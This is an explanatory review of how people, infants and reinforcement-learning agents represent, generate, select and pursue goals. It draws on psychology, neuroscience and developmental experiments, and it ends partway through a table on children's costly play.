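# How people and artificial agents represent, generate and choose goals, and why the choice is computationally hard

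## What is a goal, and how does choosing one differ from pursuing one?

A goal is a representation of a future outcome that an agent is committed to bringing about or avoiding. The agent can be a person, another animal or a machine, and the outcome can be as small as a clean plate or as large as a medical career. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists use goals to explain why an agent behaves as it does, and why it behaves differently when circumstances change. Most of their theories start with an agent that already has a goal. Researchers have given much less attention to where the goal came from and why the agent chose it.

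Take a child alone in a bedroom with some balls and an empty bin. The child decides to throw the balls into the bin from beside the bed and to count the hits. Nobody asked for this and nothing depends on it. (The example follows the games that people invented for a simulated child's bedroom in an experiment by Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*.) Simple as it is, the game involves four separate tasks:

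- **Representing** the goal. The child has to hold in mind what counts as a hit: the ball must leave the hand beside the bed and end up in the bin, and a ball that bounces out scores nothing.
- **Generating** it, which means producing a candidate goal that was not on any list given to the child.
- **Selecting** it, which means deciding which candidate, or which set of candidates, to adopt. The child could have built a tower or gone looking for a sister.
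- **Pursuing** it, which means planning and acting to achieve a goal already adopted: where to stand, how hard to throw.

Generating a goal, selecting it and pursuing it can easily happen separately. A parent who calls out "see how many you can get in" has generated a goal for the child and done most of the selecting. A child who thinks of that game but builds a tower instead has generated a goal without selecting it.

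### Ends, means and subgoals

Suppose the balls have rolled under the bed. Getting them out is a subgoal, an outcome the child adopts as a goal because it helps to reach another. The count of hits is the end, which the child wants here for its own sake. Throwing is a means, an activity that can achieve one or more goals. The same throws also clear the floor, for example, which might please a parent. Whether an outcome is an end depends on the agent's reasons. One child may want to beat yesterday's count for its own sake, while another may want to as a step towards beating an older sister.

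*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes two ways an agent can come to value a subgoal. It can learn from repeated experience that reaching a certain state tends to precede success, or it can work this out by planning, without having experienced the subgoal. In both cases, pursuing the subgoal can lead the agent away from the goal it was meant to serve. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, aims each day to beat the previous day's time. If only improvement counts, the best plan is to get slower and then improve again, over and over, so the runner must also count getting slower as a loss. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that intermediate rewards are guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they have a particular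 mathematical form, in which moving away from the final goal loses as much reward as moving towards it gains.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It has the most exact vocabulary for describing how an agent pursues a goal, and cognitive scientists have borrowed that vocabulary.

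A *state* describes the situation at one moment, including where the child is standing, where the balls and the bin are, and whether the child is holding a ball. An *action* is something the agent can do to change the state, such as stepping, picking up a ball or throwing it. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does or experiences. In the bedroom game, it could assign 1 to every thrown ball that lands and stays in the bin, and 0 to everything else. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as throwing when the child is beside the bed with a ball in hand, and fetching a ball when the child's hands are empty.

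The agent's job is to find a policy that makes the total reward large. In the standard formulation, which Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set out, the total from step *t* onwards is

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step *t* and γ, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ = 1 the total is simply the number of hits. With γ = 0.9 a hit ten steps away is worth about a third of a hit now, and the agent's total no longer agrees with the count that the child is keeping. Even in a toy case, then, the choice of how to add up rewards changes what the agent is trying to do.

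An ordinary policy pursues only one goal, so it doesn't help if the child loses interest in the bin and starts aiming for the top shelf. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the current goal as an input alongside the state, so one learner can pursue many goals and use what it learned about throwing at the bin when it aims for the shelf. For this purpose, Colas and colleagues treat a goal as a pair consisting of a compact description, which the policy takes as input, and a function that measures progress towards the goal. They distinguish a goal from a task, which in their usage is the entire problem, including the room and how things move in it. The bin game and the shelf game have the same room and the same physics, and differ only in their reward functions.

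### Rival definitions of a goal

Elliot and Fryer reviewed how psychologists had used the word "goal" and proposed in 2008 that it means a "cognitive representation of a future object" that an organism "is committed to approach or avoid". "Object" here covers any outcome. An organism that only reacts to what is in front of it has no goal under this definition, because it represents no future object. Commitment separates goals from desires. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a mango but has none in the house and is unwilling to go shopping. Because she is not committed to getting a mango, she has a desire for one but not a goal.

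Habits are harder to distinguish from goals because they also drive behaviour. The usual test is to spoil or move the reward. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned to find water at one place in a maze, after which the experimenter moves the water. If the rat, after only a little training, stops going to the old place, that suggests a goal was guiding it. If it keeps going there, habit is the more likely explanation.

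The words "or avoid" are in dispute. In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) argue that an aversive goal is a contradiction, because an animal in a bad situation aims at escape or safety, and progress towards safety is as motivating as progress towards food. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since "avoid breaking the lamp" and "keep the lamp whole" describe the same outcomes. But how a person frames a goal can affect behaviour even when the outcomes are the same, which is a reason to keep "or avoid".

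Davidson and colleagues call Elliot and Fryer's definition workable, if simplified. It does not specify what a researcher should measure or what a programmer should write, and there is no agreement on either. *What's the Goal?* (Migó and Treadway, 2026) lists several operational definitions in current use, including a desired state, a reward function, a temporally extended sub-policy and a task set. Each of these four captures only part of the bedroom game.

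*Where do goals come from?* (2014) defines a goal as a set of world states, equivalent for the agent's purposes, that the agent desires to achieve by its own action. It is a set because some facts are irrelevant. For example, a child throwing balls into a bin does not care which way up a ball lands. But a room with four balls in the bin looks the same whether the child threw them or walked over and dropped them in. Adding a record of the throws to the state solves this problem for the goal "get four hits". This is not enough for "get as many hits as possible", because no state counts as achieving it, at least until someone specifies how many hits are possible. Identity goals raise the same difficulty because, as *The Goal Concept* (Gollwitzer, 2018) observes, nobody ever finishes being a great father.

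A reward function handles the count easily, but it does not link the goal to the agent. In a standard problem, the agent receives rewards as it acts but has no access to the function that produces them, so the goal may exist only in the engineer's mind. The rewards also need interpreting. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 means nothing until someone has settled how rewards combine and which ways of behaving the totals rank above others. Some of these rankings cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, which is one reason to write goals in richer languages, such as programs. Molinaro and Collins instead treat reward as a signal that measures how well the agent is doing by its current goal, so the goal has to come first.

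A goal can be represented as a *temporally extended sub-policy*, which reinforcement-learning researchers call an option. This is a routine that runs for many steps once the agent starts it, such as fetching a ball, walking to the bed and throwing. It captures how a goal organises a stretch of behaviour but leaves out the outcome, without which we can't say that overarm and underarm throws are two ways of doing the same thing. Abel and Ho illustrate the problem with a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one on one occasion, and the big cheese and a small pink one on another. The best route bends one way for the blue cheese and the other way for the pink. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones, whereas combining the two goals and planning a new route lets it collect all three.

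In experimental psychology, a *task set* is the rules of attention and response that a person holds ready for a particular job. In an experiment published in 1904, which Gollwitzer recounts, Oskar Külpe told people which feature of a display to look for, such as the positions of the colours, and then flashed four nonsense syllables in different colours for an eighth of a second. People reported that feature very accurately but were extremely inaccurate about features he had not mentioned. This readiness is an effect of having a goal. A description of the readiness doesn't include the outcome the person is pursuing or the reason for adopting it, both of which Külpe supplied in this experiment.

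Migó and Treadway define a goal as a hidden, higher-order construct that determines which learning and decision processes operate. This definition is broad enough to cover all four operational definitions, but it omits the future outcome, which is what most people mean by "goal". Elliot and Fryer's definition keeps both the outcome and the commitment, and it allows the outcome to be represented as a state, a reward rule or something richer.

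### Choosing and pursuing

Kurt Lewin argued in the 1940s that setting a goal and striving for it follow different psychological principles. The claim had little influence until the 1980s, when Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer developed it into the Rubicon model. In this model, a person first weighs wishes by how desirable and feasible they are, then turns one into a binding goal. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer named the model for this commitment, which they likened to Caesar crossing the Rubicon on his way to civil war. The person then plans, acts and evaluates what the action achieved. In the terms used above, weighing wishes is selection, while planning and acting are pursuit. The model doesn't cover generation, because it starts with wishes the person already has.

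Gollwitzer reviews experiments that test whether people think differently before and after they decide on a goal. Some participants name an important personal problem they have not resolved, then list the good and bad consequences of acting on it and of leaving it alone, and how likely each one is. Others name a project they have decided on but not begun, then write down the steps and when, where and how they will take each one. Everyone then does an unrelated task. The deliberating participants take in more peripheral information and give pros and cons equal weight, while the planners give more weight to the pros and feel more in control of outcomes. Büttner and colleagues tracked eye movements over nature scenes in 2014 and found that planners looked more at foreground objects. Keller and Gollwitzer found in 2017 that deliberating participants stopped pumping earlier in a game where each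 pump makes a balloon more valuable but also more likely to burst.

Nenkov and Gollwitzer's 2012 study is more telling. They asked people to consider the pros and cons of pursuing a goal. Those who had not yet decided became less inclined to pursue it, while those who had already decided became more committed, apparently because they used the exercise to justify their decision. This is good evidence that deciding changes how people think, but the model needs broader evidence. Gollwitzer, who is reviewing a theory he helped to build, acknowledges that research on the acting and evaluating phases is lacking.

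A firm choice also does not ensure a successful pursuit. The strength of a person's intention correlates at only about .30 with reaching the goal, so it accounts for roughly 9 per cent of the variation. People can also reconsider their choice while pursuing a goal. Herrmann and Brandstätter followed students for 18 months and found that those who were most torn at the start about whether to continue their degree completed fewer courses in the first year and gave up sooner.

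Some researchers doubt that choosing a goal is a different kind of problem from pursuing one. On their view, which Molinaro and Collins adopt as a working assumption, it is one more decision between options of differing value, so the tools psychologists use to study choices between snacks or gambles should apply. The mindset experiments do not refute this, since people might use the same decision process in both frames of mind. Still, the two problems differ in structure, because the goal supplies the standard for judging actions only once it has been chosen. A child playing the bin game can judge a throw by whether it lands in the bin, but that standard doesn't help the child decide whether to play the game or build a tower.

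### Why researchers took the goal as given

Part of the explanation, according to O'Reilly and colleagues, is that reinforcement-learning models of the brain descend from behaviourism. Behaviourists pictured the organism as reacting to rewards and punishments, so they could explain its behaviour by its history of reinforcement, without reference to goals.

Goals fixed in advance are also convenient for researchers. A fixed reward function defines what counts as better, so engineers can compare two algorithms on the same problem. Rewards that depend only on the current state also suit dynamic programming, a family of fast methods that solve a long problem by building on the solutions to shorter ones. Even when reinforcement learning expanded to many goals, engineers normally specified which ones. In psychology experiments, giving everyone the same instruction, such as "earn as many points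 as you can", lets researchers compare participants' scores. Goal selection is harder to study because it is usually an internal choice that researchers cannot observe directly.

Bargh, Gollwitzer and Oettingen recall in *Motivation* that Festinger in 1942 and Atkinson in 1957 studied how people select tasks of varying difficulty, and concluded that they weigh the value of the outcome against their expectation of getting it. According to Gollwitzer, this research was so successful that psychologists neglected goal striving for a while. But a theory of how people weigh options does not explain where the options came from, and formal theories of learning mostly left out even the weighing.

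Researchers have neglected goal generation most. Davidson and colleagues found few, if any, experimental methods for eliciting a wide range of goals from participants, so they had to devise their own.

In a standard learning experiment, the researcher sets the states, actions, rewards and time horizon, but participants may still pursue different goals. Migó and Treadway point out that one participant may try to win as much as possible while another is mainly trying not to look foolish. Their choices will differ, and researchers using a model that assumes a single goal will mistake the difference for a fault in learning or an unusual sensitivity to punishment. Migó and Treadway suggest that this could explain some of the inconsistent findings on learning in depression and anxiety. They propose tests of this conjecture, such as checking whether the goals people report before a task predict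 the learning parameters that researchers later fit to their choices.

Explaining how people choose goals also raises a theoretical problem that is easy to miss when someone else provides the goal. If people choose goals by their value, and the value of an outcome depends on the goals they have, the explanation is circular. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) treats this circularity as vicious and proposes avoiding it by judging a candidate goal by how finely it makes the agent distinguish between situations, weighed against the resources needed to reach it. Molinaro and Collins accept that the circularity exists but are less troubled by it. Reaching a goal brings reward, which raises the goal's stored value and makes the person more likely to choose it again. They think this may be how some interests, habits and addictions take hold. This plausibly explains why a child who enjoyed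 the bin game yesterday plays it again today, but not why the child chose it the first time.

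## What does having a goal change in perception, action and reward?

Having a goal should change how a person deals with the world. Molinaro and Collins compare two skiers on the same slope, one trying to find friends and the other trying to win a slalom race. The skiers notice different things about the snow, consider different moves and find different results satisfying. In reinforcement learning terms, the goal affects the states, the actions and the rewards.

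To test this, researchers usually keep the objects the same and change the instruction. If people then respond differently to the same object, the instruction must be the cause. But besides supplying a goal, an instruction can direct attention, as Külpe's did when he told people which feature of a display to look for, or set a rule for responding. Because the experimenter provides the goal, these experiments can show what a goal does once someone has it, but not where people's own goals come from.

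### The same object under two goals

Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, asked people to imagine that they had crash-landed a cargo aircraft on a desert island. They could escape by starting a fire to signal rescuers or keeping a small boat anchored until morning. On the first day, participants rated how useful each of 120 everyday items would be for each goal. A wooden chair, for example, is good for burning but bad for anchoring, while a safe is the reverse. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.12.

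On the second day, participants did the task in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. On some trials they imagined using one item for the current goal, and on others they chose the better of two items. The researchers recruited 41 people and analysed 30, after excluding six for problems with their scans and five whose choices did not match their own ratings. Participants' ratings for the current goal predicted their choices, but their ratings for the other goal and their estimates of what the items cost did not.

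The brain data showed a similar pattern in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that neuroscientists associate with valuing options. When people chose, activity there rose with the difference in usefulness between the chosen and rejected items, but only for the current goal. When people only imagined using an item, average activity in the region did not follow usefulness, but finer patterns of activity did. Castegnetti and colleagues compared these patterns for each pair of items and found that they differed more when the items were further apart in usefulness, both in this region and in two other parts of the prefrontal cortex. By this measure, a wooden chair and a metal chair can be close together for someone who wants to sit down and far apart for someone who wants to make a fire.

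The researchers trained a program to tell high-usefulness from low-usefulness items by activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. It was right 51.8 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they trained it on one goal and tested it on the other, it was right 52.0 per cent of the time. They take this as evidence that the region represents usefulness on a common scale, which would help people compare how useful a chair is for burning with how useful a safe is for anchoring. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, towards the outer side of the frontal lobes, accuracy fell from 54.3 per cent within a goal to 50.0 per cent across goals. But the difference between the regions was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the ventromedial region differs from the dorsolateral region in this respect.

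Castegnetti and colleagues expected sensory areas, unlike the prefrontal cortex, to represent an item the same way whatever the goal. Much of the visual system did represent the item's identity consistently. But activity patterns in some visual areas also followed usefulness, and overall activity there rose with an item's usefulness for the other goal and with its price. The researchers suggest that valuable objects attract attention even when their value is irrelevant, since participants had judged every item's price and its usefulness for both goals the day before.

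It is harder to show that a goal changes what people see. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which people judged whether a blend of a face and a scene contained more face or more scene. They earned money for accurate answers, plus a bonus whenever the picture contained more of a particular category, regardless of their answer. Their answers and their brain activity were both biased towards the category that earned the bonus. This is evidence that wanting something can bias perception. But participants could do nothing to change the picture, so by Elliot and Fryer's definition they desired the bonus but did not have a goal of getting it.

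### Keeping to a target

Goals also affect how the brain represents movements. In studies that Molinaro and Collins review, the same grasping movement produced different activity in the inferior parietal lobule, a region involved in representing actions, depending on whether the purpose was to eat the object or put it somewhere. People also learn differently depending on the level at which they describe an action, such as "press the left-most key" or "press the key with the blue label", wherever that key is.

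The clearest case of a goal restricting action comes from a set of studies that Molinaro and Collins describe. Participants moved through a grid on a screen and had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. After they had planned a route to one target, they met supposedly random disruptions. The experimenters had designed one disruption to leave participants closer to the other target. It was then best to switch, but participants typically kept going towards their original target.

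Participants had more choice in this experiment than in the island experiment, because they chose between two targets, although the experimenter provided both. The chosen target was only a subgoal, since the instruction was to reach either one quickly. By sticking to it, people did worse at the task they had accepted, much like the marathon runner whose daily target gets in the way of a good finishing time. O'Reilly and colleagues had proposed that once a person engages a goal, progress towards it dominates what that person values, which would produce this behaviour. Reluctance to make a new plan could also produce it, but is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the disruption had moved people and they probably needed to adjust their route whichever target they pursued.

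### When an outcome counts as a reward

Most experiments on how people value things ask them to choose the option they like best. The most rewarding option is then also the one that best meets the goal, so researchers cannot tell which of the two a response reflects. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated reward from goal by asking people to choose the best item in some blocks and the worst in others.

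In two studies of 30 people each, the second in an fMRI scanner, participants rated how much they would like to have each of a series of products, then made hypothetical choices from sets of four. When asked to choose the best item, they decided faster if the set as a whole was attractive, as earlier studies had found, but when asked to choose the worst, they decided more slowly if the set was attractive. The two effects were nearly equal in size, and once the researchers accounted for how well the items fitted the instruction, the attractiveness of the set had no detectable effect on speed. A follow-up in which participants received one of the products gave the same result.

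Frömer and colleagues reproduced the reversal with a model in which options compete as each accumulates support, until one reaches a threshold. If support depends on reward, the model predicts faster choices for attractive sets in both tasks, which is wrong for the choose-worst task. If support depends on how well each option meets the instruction, the model's predictions are correct for both tasks.

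However, the reversal may be a general feature of matching options to an instruction, rather than specific to reward. In earlier research, people who were asked which of two items they had seen more often answered faster when both items were frequent. When asked which they had seen less often, they answered faster when both were rare. "Choose the worst" is also closer to a rule for responding than to a future outcome that someone is committed to bringing about.

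Brain activity still reflected how rewarding the options were overall. Frömer and colleagues examined a network that includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to rewards. Activity there rose with how much better the chosen item met the instruction than the rejected ones did, but not with how much more rewarding it was. Under both instructions, activity also rose with the overall attractiveness of the set, as did people's ratings of how much they liked the set. Castegnetti and colleagues had also found no signal for the difference in price between chosen and rejected items. Frömer and colleagues add that a choice that clearly meets the instruction tends to feel easy and inspire confidence, and this pleasant feeling could produce some of the apparent goal signal.

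A goal can also turn something that had no value before into a reward. *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (McDougle, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) found that people could learn from unfamiliar images in place of ordinary rewards. The images produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits, which are central to learning from reward. The researchers also found evidence that prefrontal systems for executive control, the ability to direct one's own thinking, may help give the images their value.

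*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2026) measured how much this flexibility impairs learning. Participants learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct response earned a point. In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled as the goal and the other as the non-goal, and a correct response brought up the goal image.

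The 54 students in the first experiment were roughly 3 to 10 percentage points less accurate with a single goal image throughout the block than with points. Accuracy fell further as the number of goal images in a block rose from one to four, although only one mattered on each trial. The students recognised goal images about as well as points, so the difficulty was not in noticing that they had succeeded.

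In the second experiment, 51 students learned from simple shapes. Each block had four goal images and four non-goal images. In some blocks one feature separated them; for example, every filled shape might be a goal. In others the students had to consider shape, colour and fill together. They learned better when one feature was enough, by roughly 3 to 13 percentage points, although they saw each goal image equally often in both kinds of block. They also recognised the goal images better in the one-feature blocks, but the learning advantage remained after statistically controlling for recognition errors.

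Molinaro and Collins explain these results by how people store the goal. They propose that a person first keeps the goal in working memory, the small store that holds information in use, and compares each outcome with it. If the goals are stable and simple enough, the person can reduce them to a rule such as "filled shapes are good" and move the rule into long-term memory. This leaves more working memory for learning which key to press.

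The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers inferred the kind of storage from what made learning harder and did not observe a rule moving from one store to another. How quickly people responded to goal images varied with how well they learned, as the theory predicts, but this could also be because people who know the right key expect the goal image. Molinaro and Collins also leave open whether the account holds for goals that people set themselves. A child who invents the bin game has usually decided what counts as a hit before throwing, and may not have to learn the rule from examples.

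People may also follow goals that no experimenter gave them. Suppose someone learns about an option worth 5 points alongside one worth 1, and about an option worth 7 alongside one worth 10. The person may later value the 5 more highly than the 7, which psychologists call context-dependent valuation. In their earlier review, Molinaro and Collins suggest that people set themselves the goal of picking the best available option, and that meeting this goal adds to the reward. This would explain the preference, because only the 5 was the best option available when it was offered. But a person with no such goal would show the same preference if the brain scaled each outcome to the range on offer, since 5 is the top of one range and 7 is the bottom of the other. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need evidence of the goal besides the preference itself.

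### Which experiences count as the same

In all these experiments, a goal makes some differences matter and others irrelevant. Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, turn this into a definition. In standard reinforcement learning, a designer first decides what the states are and then assigns rewards to them. Amir and colleagues start with the goal and derive the states from it. They call the results *telic states*, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. The definition has five steps:

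1. An *experience* is a finite sequence of observations and actions, such as everything a child sees and does during one throw.
2. In a fixed environment, a policy makes some experiences more likely than others. It therefore produces a probability distribution over experiences.
3. A *goal* is a ranking of these distributions. A ≽ B means that distribution A is at least as desirable as distribution B.
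4. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the two are equivalent for that goal.
5. A *telic state* is a complete group of equivalent distributions. Every distribution belongs to exactly one group.

One simple way to produce the ranking is to list the experiences that count as success and prefer whichever distribution gives them the higher total probability. Imagine that the child in the bedroom can throw in four ways, with these chances of success under three different goals:

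| Way of throwing | Ball lands in the bin | Ball lands in the bin off the wall | Ball lands in the bin from an underarm throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overarm, straight | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Underarm, straight | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Overarm, off the wall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Underarm, off the wall | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If the child only wants the ball in the bin, the two straight throws form one telic state and the two wall throws form a less desirable one. The child can ignore the difference between overarm and underarm. If the child wants trick shots off the wall, the groups stay the same but their order reverses, as the order of the products did when Frömer and colleagues asked for the worst one. If only underarm throws count, there are three telic states. The straight underarm throw is best, and the underarm throw off the wall comes next. The two overarm throws, which the first goal kept apart, now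 form one group because neither can succeed.

Two distributions rarely have exactly the same chance of success outside invented examples, so Amir and colleagues let the agent treat them as equivalent if their chances differ by no more than a small tolerance. But this may not sort them into clear groups. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a throw that succeeds 30 per cent of the time is equivalent to one that succeeds 38 per cent of the time, which is equivalent to one that succeeds 46 per cent of the time, but the first and last are not equivalent to each other. Fixed cut-offs avoid this problem by dividing the chances of success into ranges that don't overlap.

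Amir and colleagues use cut-offs in their example, where an agent takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to finish in a region on the right and not in one on the left. Its policies fall into three telic states: those that favour the right by at least 0.1 in probability, those that favour the left by at least that much, and those in between. The agent can change its policy only by a limited amount in one update. When the researchers moved the right-hand region slightly further away, the agent could no longer reach the telic state that favours the right in one update. Their algorithm added an intermediate telic state, which in effect gave the agent a more detailed goal.

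However, a ranking leaves out commitment. Janet craves a mango but won't go shopping for one. She also ranks experiences with mangoes above experiences without them, so her craving counts as a goal by this definition. Telic states can describe what a person's preferences make relevant, but they don't explain what changes when the person decides to act on those preferences.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* derives some explicitly speculative predictions about the brain from the theory. One is that the brain will represent the motivational side of two sequences of experience differently only if the person prefers one in a way that matters to the goal. The prefrontal patterns that Castegnetti and colleagues found are broadly consistent with this, although they concern single objects and vary by degree, whereas telic states have sharp boundaries. The overall reward signal that Frömer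 and colleagues found is harder to reconcile with the theory, because it was present even when the attractiveness of the set was irrelevant to the instruction. A defender of the theory could reply that participants still wanted nice things while picking the worst one. That may well be true, but the same reply could protect the theory from almost any result unless researchers measure such background goals separately.

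## When do infants and children understand goals and begin to invent their own?

Infants can't tell a researcher what they were trying to do, so most of what psychologists know about how babies understand goals comes from measuring how long they look at things. In a typical experiment, a researcher shows an infant the same event until the infant's looking time falls to a preset level, which psychologists call habituation. The researcher then shows two altered versions of the event, one that fits what the infant should now expect and one that doesn't. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* explains that if infants look longer at one version, they must be using what they saw earlier to tell the two apart.

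Researchers usually infer surprise from the longer look, but infants also look longer at things that are merely new or eye-catching. A good design therefore makes the most familiar movement the one that should surprise them.

### Reaches, detours and effort

In experiments published in 1998, Amanda Woodward tested whether infants see a reach as directed at a goal. Nine-month-olds watched a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys. Once the infants lost interest, Woodward swapped the toys' positions. The person then reached either along a new path to the old toy or along the old path to the new toy. Infants looked longer when the person grasped the new toy, even though the arm moved exactly as before. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern, and Woodward found the pattern again in six-month-olds.

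György Gergely and colleagues had shown in 1995 that infants also have expectations about the route an agent takes to its goal. Their 12-month-olds watched an animated circle jump over a barrier to reach another circle. Once the barrier was removed, the infants looked longer when the circle jumped again than when it went straight across, even though the jump was familiar. Infants who had first seen the same jump with the barrier out of the way showed no such difference. *Better Together* found a similar expectation at 14 months: infants looked for 10.3 seconds on average when an agent took the harder way to its goal and 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one.

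Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants can combine these two kinds of knowledge. They proposed that infants expect an agent to choose whatever gives it the most utility *U*:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

Here R(S) is the reward of reaching state *S*, and C(A) is the cost of action *A*. Suppose a triangle is worth 5 to an agent and costs 3 to reach, while a square is worth 1 and costs 2. The utilities are 2 and −1, so the agent will probably go to the triangle. An observer who sees only the actions can reason backwards with Bayes' theorem:

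P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | C, R) · P(R, C)

The observer starts with some idea of which rewards and costs are plausible, P(R, C), and gives more weight to those that would have made the action likely.

The experiments gave infants just enough information to do this. An animated agent jumped a low barrier to reach one target but turned back from a medium one. For the other target, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one. If jumping the three barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first target must be worth between 1 and 2 units to the agent and the second between 2 and 3. The agent approached and refused each target equally often, so counting visits would not show which one it valued more. The agent then stood on level ground, midway between the targets, and chose one.

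Infants looked longer when the agent chose the target it had done less to reach. In the barrier experiment, 24 infants looked at this choice for an average of 28.4 seconds and at the other for 21.8 seconds. A second experiment, also with 24 infants, replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness to control for distance and speed. The averages were 30.9 and 27.1 seconds. A third, with 32 infants, used gaps of different widths, so the agent no longer had to climb or jump higher for one target than for the other, and the averages were 23.1 and 17.5 seconds. Across all 80 infants, the effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations.

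Liu and colleagues did not determine whether infants think of this cost as effort or as physical force, or whether they consider other costs, such as risk. *Dangerous Ground* has since reported that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

### Do infants see a goal or only a pattern?

Infants in these experiments might instead be tracking regularities in what they see, without representing anyone's goal. In the simplest version of this explanation, an infant who has often seen a hand touch a toy may associate the two and look longer when the hand touches something else.

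Woodward tested this by replacing the arm with an inanimate object of about the same size that touched the toy in the same way. Nine-month-olds did not look longer when this object went to the new toy. Six-month-olds also did not show the pattern when an inanimate object with finger-like parts grasped the toy. In later work, infants who saw a person drop the back of her hand onto a toy did not single out her connection with that toy. Woodward concluded in a review that neither repeated contact nor the way an action draws attention to an object readily explains what infants do.

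According to *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, infants who see a hand repeatedly grasp a lone toy typically do not look longer when the hand later takes a different toy. Association does not easily explain this either, because a link between hand and toy should form at least as easily when no other toy is present. Infants may need to see a choice before they can tell what someone prefers, but *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* found that even without evidence of a preference, they expected an agent to keep pursuing the same object when new ones appeared, if its earlier action had been efficient. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reviews related evidence that an inefficient action can prevent infants from encoding a goal.

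The importance of efficiency suggests a subtler lean interpretation, which György Gergely and Gergely Csibra set out in 2003. An infant could connect an action, the obstacles around it and its result, and expect the action to be an efficient way of getting that result, without attributing any mental state to the agent. If a goal is a representation that an agent is committed to, such an infant understands goal-directed action but does not yet understand goals.

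Both targets were equally easy to reach in the test, so the ten-month-olds that Liu and colleagues tested could not have relied on efficiency alone. They must have remembered something about how much the agent valued each target. Liu and colleagues compared their model with simpler ones based only on effort, only on reward, or on particular visual cues. Only the full model accounted for all their findings and for the earlier experiments they included.

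A sceptic could argue that infants responded only to the pairing of the preferred target with the higher barrier, steeper ramp or wider gap, although it is hard to see why this pairing alone would make them expect the agent to choose that target. A stronger objection is that infants may have remembered only how much the agent would do for each target. They could use this fact about the agent's behaviour without thinking that the agent imagines a future outcome.

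Eye movements don't settle whether infants understand goals. An infant who expects a hand to go to a particular toy might look at the toy before the hand arrives, and *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports that infants do this in Woodward's task. However, *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* found that looking times and predictive eye movements can lead to different conclusions. Also, in many eye-movement experiments the hand takes the same path each time, so infants can predict where it will stop without considering the goal.

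Researchers also disagree about where this ability comes from. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up without help, look equally long whichever toy the hand takes in Woodward's task. They may need to reach for things themselves to understand reaching, and some researchers have tested this by giving infants sticky mittens that pick up toys on contact. Liu (2021) proposes that three-month-olds don't yet know that reaching makes things happen, and tested whether they could learn this without motor training. Woo (2023) argues in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* that infants can infer the goal of a reach with no experience of reaching.

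By four months, infants' pupils respond to some irrational actions, but only if there is a barrier in the scene. At six months, their pupils respond even without a barrier. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* leaves open whether this sensitivity is innate or comes from watching people act efficiently.

### Taking the long way round

A child who can work out what other people are trying to do can also copy their goals. Molinaro and Collins call this goal contagion and suggest that people get many of their goals this way. It is harder to say when children start to invent goals, because a baby who bangs a cup on the table may be trying to make a noise or may have no goal.

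Some early exploration is clearly selective. *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023) describes studies in which 11-month-olds tended to bang an object that had apparently passed through a solid wall, but to drop one that had apparently defied gravity. In related work, infants stopped exploring like this once they saw an explanation, such as a hole in the wall. This behaviour makes sense as a way to learn something, but it is less obvious what children gain when they decide to go down a slide backwards or cross the dining room without touching the floor.

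Chu and Schulz tested whether children put in needless effort specifically when they play. In one experiment, 38 four- and five-year-olds each did two tasks in different rooms. One room had pencils in a cup within easy reach and others stuck high on a wall. The other had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. For one task, the experimenter said she needed the item and asked the child to help, and for the other, she suggested that the child play a game to get it.

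In two further experiments, children searched for things instead of fetching them. In one, a ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer on one side of the room or in one of twelve drawers on the other. A child who starts with the single drawer opens an average of 4.25 drawers to find the ball, while a child who starts with the twelve opens 9.75. In the other experiment, children looked for a button that played music on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. The children first searched because they needed the ball or the music for another toy. They then played hide-and-seek and chose where to search.

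| Task | Age | Costlier option when the task had a practical purpose | Costlier option when playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | 4–5 | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
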